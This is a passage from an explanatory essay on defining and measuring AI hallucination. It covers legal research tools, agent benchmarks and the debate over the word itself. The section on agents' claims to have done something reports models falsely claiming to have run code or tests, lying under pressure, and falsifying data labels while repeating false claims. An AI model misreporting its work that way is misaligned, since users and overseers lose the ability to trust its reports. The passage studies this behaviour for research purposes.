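Their argument begins with the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to identify the wrong answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and published methods mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

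Models distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones too poorly to eliminate errors by declining to answer without also withholding many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model answers 25 percent of questions wrongly and its confidence signal has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, it has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28 percent. If the model hedges its doubtful answers instead, users still get the correct ones.

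Under a definition based on tone alone, a model that began every answer with "possibly" would never hallucinate. Yona and colleagues therefore require the hedge to match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This requirement combines the first and third senses of confidence, and it classifies some answers differently than the definition of confabulation does.

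| The wrong answer is | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues | Hallucination for Yona and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive, and changes between samples | Yes | Yes |
| Assertive, and the same every time | No | Yes, though an "honest mistake" |
| Hedged, and changes between samples | Yes | No |
| Hedged, and the same every time | No | Unclear, because the hedge does not match |

The proposal also has a practical drawback. Someone who reads "It may be Sydney" can't tell whether the hedge is appropriate without asking the model again several times, so the same sentence could be judged differently depending on which model wrote it.

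High probability should not be a condition for hallucination. Requiring it would exclude many of the hallucinated translations and most of the unstable answers that semantic entropy detects, although these mislead readers just as much. Requiring the same answer every time would also exclude the unstable answers, and requiring instability would exclude consistent errors, such as telling every user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Probability and stability are useful for finding errors and sorting them into narrower classes, such as confabulations and delusions.

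Tone matters, but it needs no separate condition because it already affects what the answer claims. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, as an atlas will show. "It is probably Sydney" makes a weaker claim, and Liu and colleagues are right that an evaluator should not treat the two as the same. An atlas can't show whether "probably" was justified. To judge that, an evaluator has to check whether many answers with the same hedge are right about as often as the word suggests. SimpleQA avoids the problem by ignoring the hedge, so a model gets no credit for expressing doubt.

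## Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucination

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief based on the answers. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, six of the court opinions it cited did not exist. The made-up text of one, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", also cited real decisions for things they do not say. For example, it cited *In re Rimstat*, which is about misconduct by lawyers, to support a point about bankruptcy.

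Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Its entry for Mata lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones, one false quotation and a $5,000 fine. According to the vendor Vaquill, the database held 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also puts the total above 2,000.

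The true number of such filings is certainly higher. Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings Charlotin cannot easily find.

Fabricated cases are the most common problem in the database. When the database held about 1,800 entries, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gave rough totals of 1,500 for fabricated case law, 750 for misrepresented case law and 500 for false quotations. Misrepresentation is harder to notice, so part of the difference may be that judges and opposing lawyers catch it less often.

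### What the vendors promised

ChatGPT had answered Schwartz from its parametric knowledge. Legal publishers instead offered tools that used retrieval-augmented generation. Such a tool searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question and passes them, with the question, to a language model, which writes an answer with links to its sources. If someone asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can read the year in a retrieved record instead of recalling it.

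LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed that its assistant does not make up facts. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext and owns the research service Westlaw, claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that the companies disagreed on what "hallucination" meant. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined it as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. The LexisNexis claim could be true only if it meant that each link leads to a real document.

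### A false statement or a false citation

Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. They first judge whether a response is correct, incorrect or a refusal. It is incorrect if anything in it is false, and a refusal if it gives no answer or an irrelevant one. They then judge whether each correct response is grounded, meaning that its main legal claims cite sources that support them. A correct response is misgrounded if it cites an unsuitable source, and ungrounded if it cites no source for a main claim.

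They illustrate this with sample answers they made up to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The table adds an answer that cites a fabricated case, and compares their verdicts with those of someone who counts only fabricated citations as hallucinations.

| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Counting only invented citations |
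|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Accurate | No hallucination |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| Yes, citing a case that does not exist | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Yes, without a citation | Incomplete | No hallucination |
| No, without a citation | Hallucination | No hallucination |

*Miranda* is a real 1966 decision about what the police must tell suspects before questioning them, so it does not support a claim about marriage. Magesh and colleagues count an answer that cites it for such a claim as a hallucination, even if the claim is true, because a lawyer who copied the answer into a brief would be telling the judge something false about *Miranda*. A vendor who promises only that citations are real could still point out that the link works, and a benchmark that checks only the answer, as SimpleQA does, would mark it correct.

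They are right to reject the vendors' narrow sense of hallucination for a research tool. As they point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations by that standard. Citing a source implies that it supports the preceding sentence, and in the *Miranda* answer that implied claim is false. If citations are read as claims in this way, their rule also fits the definition of Liu and colleagues.

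Maynez and colleagues count true information that a summary adds to an article as an extrinsic hallucination, but here a true statement without a source, such as the uncited "yes", is only incomplete. A developer could therefore lower a tool's hallucination rate by removing doubtful citations from correct answers, which would then count as incomplete.

Westlaw's tool may already remove some citations. The researchers noticed that it sometimes repeated a point from a case that a higher court had overruled, without citing the case. They suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw marks with a red flag. They still count the false statement as a hallucination, but someone who checked only the citations would miss it, and a lawyer would not see the flagged citation, which is the best clue that something is wrong.

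### When the tool chooses its own source

In translation and summarization, the user supplies the source, so researchers can check whether the output is faithful to it. A legal research tool retrieves its own source and may retrieve the wrong one. If the model then reports that source accurately, the answer is faithful to it but can still mislead.

Magesh and colleagues describe an answer that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave to a question about abortion law. The answer presented the "undue burden" standard as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older one, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Such an answer could pass a test of faithfulness like Vectara's.

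Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the model received, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to be the law that governs the question. For example, they class an accurate report of a decision from the wrong state as misgrounded. Their test therefore covers the whole product, including its search, and not just the language model. This makes it more useful to a lawyer, but assessing groundedness then requires legal judgement as well as a comparison of two texts.

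Some classifications are still debatable. The researchers count a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, but they concede that it might help a lawyer begin a search.

### The questions and the grading

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results.

- 80 were general research questions, including 20 from practice bar exams, such as whether a man who tries to burn down his own warehouse has attempted arson if he wrongly believes that this is a crime.
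- 70 concerned points on which the law had changed or differed between courts.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that people who walk past solar panels commit theft if they absorb some of the sunlight.

Between March and May 2024, they put these to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without retrieval, instructing it to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers more comparable with the legal tools', but also discouraged it from expressing uncertainty, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval a little.

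People with legal training graded every response by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original labels, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the labels on 85.4 percent of them (a kappa of 0.77), which is good agreement for open-ended legal answers.

The grading was strict in places. A response with a false statement counted as incorrect even if the statement did not matter to the question. Ten of the 202 questions asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation. An answer that left out the court where the guide requires it counted as incorrect, and therefore as a hallucination. Few people would call that omission a hallucination, but ten questions cannot account for much of the result.

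### The rates

The table gives percentages of all questions. Incomplete answers are refusals and correct answers without adequate citations.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

Some of these figures vary by a percentage point within the paper, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the same researchers, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate above 34 percent. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found rates of 58 to 82 percent for general-purpose chatbots on legal questions, but it used different questions.

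Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate over all questions, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable when it gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 46 percent for Ask Practical Law AI and 44 percent for Westlaw. As in the closed-book tests, a tool can have a low overall rate because it seldom answers.

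Length also matters, because one false statement is enough for a response to count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were independent and equally likely in every sentence, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise their hallucination rate from 17 to about 26 percent. On this rough estimate, length explains around half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

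The published rates combine false statements with false citations, so they do not show how much lower the rates would be if only false statements counted. Because the researchers did not assess the citations in incorrect answers, the study does not establish how often those answers also misrepresented their sources. The vendors' definition would certainly give much lower figures, since most of the examples in the paper involve real cases.

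### Real cases, wrongly described

Several of Westlaw's answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. One cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the loan money returned. The Court had decided that receiving collateral does not count as the return of any of the money. Another answer attributed a promise about intellectual property in the online game *Second Life* to a court, when the defendant, the game's operator, had made it. A third said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

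Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case by a different judge.

The researchers compared the answers with the lists of retrieved documents to work out what had caused the hallucinations. A single hallucination could have more than one cause.

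| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found suitable documents and then misdescribed them, much as a summarization system can misrepresent an article. Lexis+ AI's errors more often came from the search. These explanations are estimates, because the products show which documents they retrieved but not which passages the model received.

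Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They seem right about detection. Avianca's lawyers discovered most of the fake cases when they couldn't find them, but someone would have to read the *Robers* decision to notice the error about it. How much harm an error does depends on whether the legal point is true. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers win despite hallucinated citations because they were right on the merits. A lawyer who cited *Miranda* for same-sex marriage would at least have the law right, unlike one who relied on the answer about *Robers*.

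### The dispute over the products and the later evidence

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI was arguably the wrong product for many of the questions, because it searches guidance written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and not court decisions. This helps to explain why 62 percent of its answers were incomplete. Magesh and colleagues reply that Thomson Reuters markets this guidance for general legal research and had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

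Thomson Reuters granted access to Westlaw's tool after the first results appeared, and the researchers added it to the revised version. Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones. The original choice of product had therefore made Thomson Reuters look worse at answering questions, but not at avoiding hallucinations.

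After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool. It then described its promise as "not perfection", but linked legal citations that are all free of hallucination. A tool could keep that promise and still have the 17 percent hallucination rate found in the study, since a link to a real but irrelevant case would satisfy it. Magesh and colleagues also mention a report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, so the first version may not always have met even this narrow promise.

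Another objection is that the questions were harder than those lawyers usually ask. The researchers accept that their rates are not estimates for everyday use, but say they wanted to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. A difficult set of questions is fair for that purpose. The tools also hallucinated on general research questions, which are closest to their normal use.

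The study appeared in a law journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17 to 33 percent as the rate at which such systems hallucinate. That is too general, because the figures describe three products in the spring of 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers changed while the researchers were testing it. The library also cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example of the problem, but one case can show only that the problem persists, not how common it is.

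Charlotin's database has the same limitation. According to The Straits Times, the database suggests that specialized legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, though still fallible. But nobody knows how many filings were prepared with each type of tool, and people without a lawyer, who account for most of the cases, are less likely to have access to the specialized ones.

Judges have penalized lawyers for inaccurate quotations as well as invented cases. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer had known that a first draft, written by the chatbot Claude, contained fabricated quotations, and had asked Claude to correct them.

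## Agents that report things that do not exist

An agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, for example on a web page or among the files on a computer. It acts on its own answers, whereas a lawyer decides what to do with an answer from a legal research tool. At each step, a program gives the model its instructions, a record of its earlier steps and a description of the current page or files. The model replies with an action, often after a few sentences of reasoning, and the program carries it out and returns the result. If the model is wrong about what is on the page, it may click the wrong thing or send a message to the wrong person.

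### A button that is not on the page

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has fields for the card number and security code, and two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a command to click a button called "submit-btn" and explains, "I will now click the Submit button to complete the payment." Both the command and the explanation wrongly imply that the page has a Submit button. The reference for judging this output is the page's code, which overrides the user's mistaken mention of a Submit button.

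Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from two other failures, in which the agent's beliefs about the page are correct. In a planning error, the agent chooses a bad action, such as clicking "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number. In a failure to follow instructions, it ignores the goal, perhaps by clicking "Cancel". A clearer description of the page might prevent a hallucination, but it would not help with the other two failures because the agent already reads the page correctly.

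The distinction is hard to apply when an agent gives no reasons. An agent that issues a command to click "submit-btn" may be treating the button as present, or it may be trying a likely name to see what happens.

An agent can also have a false belief without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the page has a Submit button but the agent's internal picture of the page leaves it out. If the agent replies that it is unsure how to finish, it has not hallucinated, because it has claimed nothing false, but the payment still fails.

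### Actions that do not fit what the agent was shown

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to its instructions, to the history of its earlier steps or to what it currently observes. An agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it uses made-up software commands, to the history if it redoes a finished step, and to what it observes if it clicks a button that isn't there.

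The researchers treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, and one of their cases includes both a hallucinated action and one that was only wrong. In a simulated company, an agent had to message two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the conversation with Mark but combined the click and the name in one invalid command. This action was wrong but not hallucinated, because the researchers attribute it to ignorance of how to operate web pages. The agent then hallucinated when it assumed that it had reached Mark, although the page still showed the conversation with Mike, and it sent Mark's password to Mike.

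Such errors are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path each time. The researchers therefore ran agents in six existing test environments, picked out steps where a hallucination was likely, and saved everything the model had received at that point. They kept only the steps where this material was enough to make the right decision. Each tested model then had to produce the next action from the same material. The researchers also had another model, o4-mini, write variants of the test cases to get more of them.

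The saved steps cover six kinds of situation:

- questions outside the agent's task;
- pages that did not change as expected;
- goals that the agent cannot reach;
- unclear or misleading instructions;
- histories with repeated or failed actions;
- pop-ups.

In a case of the first kind, a simulated colleague asked an agent how long an inspection would keep some software repositories offline. The agent answered "about 1-2 weeks", though nothing in its material gave a duration.

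The judge, again o4-mini, reads the agent's reasoning and action and gives 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination. An agent that searched elsewhere to find the length of the inspection would get 1 point, because a single saved step cannot show whether the agent would eventually have admitted that it did not know. The hallucination rate is the share of steps that score 0.

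Among the 11 models with complete results, the hallucination rate ranged from 29.0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. It was between 41 and 65 percent for goals that could not be reached, and between 0 and 15 percent for pop-ups. The researchers chose these steps because agents tend to fail at them, so the figures do not measure how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work.

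The judge matched the human score on 75.6 percent of the 160 samples that people had also scored. That is accurate enough to show that hallucinated actions were common at these steps, but probably too coarse to rank models with close results, such as GPT-4o at 33.9 percent and Qwen2.5-32B at 32.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' definition is also broader than that of Liu and colleagues. It includes actions that violate the task's goal, which Liu and colleagues would call a failure to follow instructions if the agent's beliefs were correct. It also covers an agent that gets distracted by a pop-up, although the pop-up is on the page and the agent may have no false belief about it.

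### Environments with a known answer

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), who also produced the Submit example, built a test that needs no judge. In *HalluWorld*, they ask models questions about three kinds of environment and count a wrong answer as a hallucination.

The first kind is the gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares and deals with keys, doors, fire and floods. It has 33 levels and 839 questions, with answers taken from the game's record. In one level, the agent pushed a boulder aside, picked up the grey key underneath and used it to open a locked grey door. When the researchers asked why the agent could open the door, o3-mini answered that the door was unlocked, and GPT-4o answered that it had pushed the boulder. Some levels also contain notice boards with false information. When a board conflicts with what the agent has observed, the agent should trust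 its own observations.

The 350 chess questions use positions from online puzzles, changed by 14 random legal moves so that memorized games help little. A chess program computes the answers. Some questions ask whether one piece can capture another or whether a hypothetical move would leave a player in check. In others, the model gets only a list of moves and has to count the captures.

The third kind of environment is the terminal, where a user controls a computer by typing commands. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini attempt 110 software tasks, then asked other models 529 questions about the records of these attempts. They chose a weak agent because they expected it to leave longer and messier records. In one record, a script that was supposed to train a model counted the training examples and saved a file of results without doing any training. The question was whether the saved model contained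 anything learned from the training data, and the correct answer was that the record contradicts this.

The reference answers are less reliable in the terminal tasks than in the other two, because GPT-5.4 wrote both the questions and the answers from the records. It also rated how clearly each question could be answered. A fixed rule compares a model's answer with GPT-5.4's, so if GPT-5.4 misread a record, a model that read it correctly would count as hallucinating.

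The table gives hallucination rates in percent for two models with extended reasoning. Perceptual questions are about something in the current view, memory questions are about earlier observations, and causal questions are about why something happened or what would happen next. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognizes the limits of its evidence, and combined questions require several pieces of evidence.

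| Model and environment | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, gridworld | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworld | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | not tested | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |

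GPT-5.5 almost never misreported what was directly in view. It was weaker on causal questions in the gridworld and uncertainty questions in the terminal. Liu and colleagues interpret the uncertainty errors as a failure to admit that something cannot be determined. That may be only part of the explanation, because in both of their published examples of these questions, the correct answer is that the record contradicts a claim.

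Accurate written information sometimes increased hallucination. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning hallucinated on 42.0 percent of questions with an accurate notice board and 28.4 percent without one. Extended reasoning had mixed effects in the gridworld, lowering the model's perceptual errors from 3.7 to 1.7 percent but raising its causal errors from 20.1 to 25.2 percent. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate steps.

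In chess, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was wrong 48.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 0.3 percent with it. Models without reasoning usually had 256 tokens for their answer, while reasoning models had another 16,000 for reasoning, so such comparisons partly reflect the amount of computation. Several models without reasoning were also wrong on about half of the perceptual chess questions, which is the rate expected from random guessing because the questions are all yes-or-no. These models may have been guessing or miscalculating, and neither is quite the false belief about the environment that the Submit example illustrates.

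### Claims to have done something

An agent would be making a false report if it told the user "I trained the model on your data" after the script had saved a model without training it, or "The payment has gone through" after clicking a button that was not there. In 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, claimed to have run code that it had not run.

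Anyone with the log of an agent's actions can check its claims about what it did, but the log does not show why the model made them. Suppose an agent writes "I ran the tests and they passed", and the log contains no test run. The model may have lost track of its actions, or it may have produced the sentence that usually ends a programmer's report. Either would make the statement a hallucination in the usual sense. The statement would be deceptive if the model had registered that it ran no tests but reported a test run to make the work look finished.

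Researchers at Anthropic describe an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge. By this standard, an honest agent can still report a test run that never happened, if it believes the run happened. Liu and colleagues want to restrict "hallucination" to incorrect beliefs and exclude cases where a model knows it is uncertain but answers confidently because training rewarded it for doing so. But their formal definition requires only that a claim be false, so it would also count a lie about the tests as a hallucination.

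A first step in telling hallucination from deception is to check the model's input. If the input still contains a message that the test program failed to start, the model had the information to report this correctly. If the relevant part of the log has dropped out of the input, a made-up account is more likely to be a hallucination. Having the information does not prove deception, though, since Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly.

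A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of why it made a false claim. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that when a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have completed a task, the cause can be unclear: it may be hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. They report that the visible reasoning of reasoning models often shows that the deception is intentional.

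Researchers can also change the model's incentives and see whether its statements change. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and reports that leading models often lie under pressure even though most score well on tests of truthfulness. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the outside evaluator Apollo Research varied the stakes of a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The model could evidently do the task correctly when told why accuracy mattered. The warning might have made it more careful, but in some follow-up conversations it repeated its false claims or withheld corrections,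 which is harder to explain as carelessness.

A false report may be deliberate even if the model's reasoning contains no evidence of this. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write such evidence into its reasoning. The company also warns that it can be hard to tell honest mistakes from strategic behaviour by looking only at a model's actions.

OpenAI nevertheless classifies false reports of actions as deception. The system card's section on hallucinations covers only factual errors, measured on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. A separate section on deception covers false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks, and work supposedly continuing in the background. On coding tasks chosen to provoke such claims, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable,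 and Sol's final message omitted this ten times as often as Astra's.

The search test counts any final message that omits the problem, whether the model concealed it or overlooked it, so "deception" here means leaving the user with a false belief, whether or not the model intended to. This is a reasonable way to assess a product, because a user who wrongly believes the tests have passed may release faulty software in either case. OpenAI is concerned because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise.

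Anthropic appears to classify hallucination differently. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's audit tracks "input hallucination" as one of several failures related to honesty. Readers therefore cannot rely on the headings to compare the two companies. For example, the hallucination results in OpenAI's system card would improve if Astra's successor made fewer factual errors, even if it falsely claimed more often to have run tests.

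## The dispute over the word

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what counts as hallucination, but both use the word. Some psychiatrists, philosophers and linguists object to applying it to software at all, and have proposed several replacements.

### Perception without a stimulus

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*, a historical review, credits the psychiatrist Esquirol with introducing the word to the field. By his definition, people hallucinate when they are completely convinced that they are sensing something, although nothing outside them has stimulated their senses. According to *Hallucinations and related concepts*, the later psychiatrist Ey set three conditions: the experience seems sensory, the person is convinced it is real, and no real object is present.

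A language model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate fits this description badly. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake them for reality. Undark's essay *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) adds that they have no beliefs in the conventional sense, which would rule out Ey's second condition too. The model is also responding to a prompt, which is a stimulus of a kind.

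The objection is weaker for systems that process images. When a model gives a licence plate number from a photograph that nobody attached, it describes visual details without having received an image. This behaviour looks much like a hallucination, whether or not the model experiences anything.

Østergaard and Nielbo argued in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that the term "hallucination" is imprecise and may stigmatize patients. According to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they prefer "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization" for answers that neither the input nor the training data justify. They asked GPT-3.5 for advice on the wording. These names suit some errors, but neither describes a plain invented fact. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, it offered no premises for the date and stated no general rule.

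### Confabulation

Smith and colleagues recommend "confabulation", the psychiatric term for supplying incorrect details without realizing they are incorrect or intending to deceive. It can occur in dementia, in schizophrenia and after brain injuries. A patient who cannot remember yesterday might describe a visit to the shops that never took place. On this view, a language model does something similar when it builds an answer from learned patterns. Smith and colleagues concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

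Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, also prefers "confabulation", arguing that "hallucination" implies an error of perception. That criticism is fair when a model answers from its parametric knowledge. It is less fair when a vision-language model misreads a chart, or when a summarization system reports a ferry from Dover to Calais as going from Calais to Dover. In those cases the system had the material in its input, so a word for faulty memory misidentifies the error.

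The comparison with memory fits poorly even for closed-book answers. *Confabulating Instead of Hallucinating in ChatGPT and Generative AI Errors* (2023) describes confabulations as ill-grounded memories, but also explains that language models work from probabilistic relationships among words, not from memories of facts or events. If so, they lack the kind of memory that could go wrong in this way. One can reply that parametric knowledge is close enough to memory for a metaphor, but the metaphor then depends on a loose resemblance between software and a human faculty, which was the complaint against "hallucination".

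*Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of such output, calls both words "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry". Smith and colleagues deny any wish to portray models as human, and say they want only a more precise metaphor. Confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, so they extend the metaphor by comparing a language model to an unchecked left hemisphere and human oversight to the missing right one. Human oversight in medicine is sensible advice with or without this comparison.

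Researchers who use "confabulation" have given it incompatible meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for those that persist whatever the random seed, temperature or prompt, and attributes them to missing information. The paper's other class, "semantic illusion", covers errors that a model makes despite having the information. The name comes from an experiment on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even if they know the ark was Noah's.

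If a model has no information about the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in every sample and under every prompt, the 2026 paper would class the answer as a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. Other definitions are broader than both. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the terminology, lists one under which any plausible but incorrect answer is a confabulation, which makes "confabulation" a synonym for "hallucination", the word it was supposed to replace.

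### Bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for the truth.

1. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter need not say anything false, because what he misrepresents is what he is up to.
2. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next. Its aim, insofar as it has one, is to produce text that looks human.
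3. To lie is to state a falsehood deliberately, and to hallucinate is to state one blamelessly because of misleading input. Both require some concern for truth, and language models have none.
4. Text produced without concern for truth is bullshit, so the output of language models is bullshit.

In passages reproduced in Language Log's blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his enterprise, which seems to require an intention. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. In a recorded explanation, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries says that hard bullshit is closer to what Frankfurt means "in at least some moods".

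Hicks and colleagues are confident that language models produce soft bullshit. They present the claim that models produce hard bullshit as more controversial because it depends on whether a model has intentions. They argue that if a model's design can give it intentions, a model designed to seem concerned with truth is attempting to mislead. But the developers chose the design, so the accusation of misleading people applies more naturally to them.

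The argument applies to true output as well as false. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". A model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital is therefore bullshitting as much as one that names Sydney. This is a consistent account of how the text is produced, but "bullshit" fails as a replacement for "hallucination" because it would cover everything a model writes, and users would still need another word for the wrong answers.

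Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that a model can bullshit, meaning that it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, and that the tendency depends on how the particular model works, as it does with human speakers.

Much of the dispute depends on what "concern" means. If it means caring as a person does, then no software has any, and a pocket calculator that displays 4 for 2 + 2 is also producing soft bullshit. Hicks and colleagues can exclude the calculator because its designers built it to give correct sums, and they do appeal to design when they say that language models are not designed to represent the world accurately. But then whether a given model produces soft bullshit depends on how its developers trained it, and cannot follow from the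 fact that it predicts words.

On this second reading, evidence about the inside of models is relevant. Token probabilities, the spread of sampled answers and classifiers trained on a model's internal state all help to separate right answers from wrong ones, though imperfectly. To refute the argument, this information must also affect what the model writes, since a human bullshitter may know the truth and disregard it.

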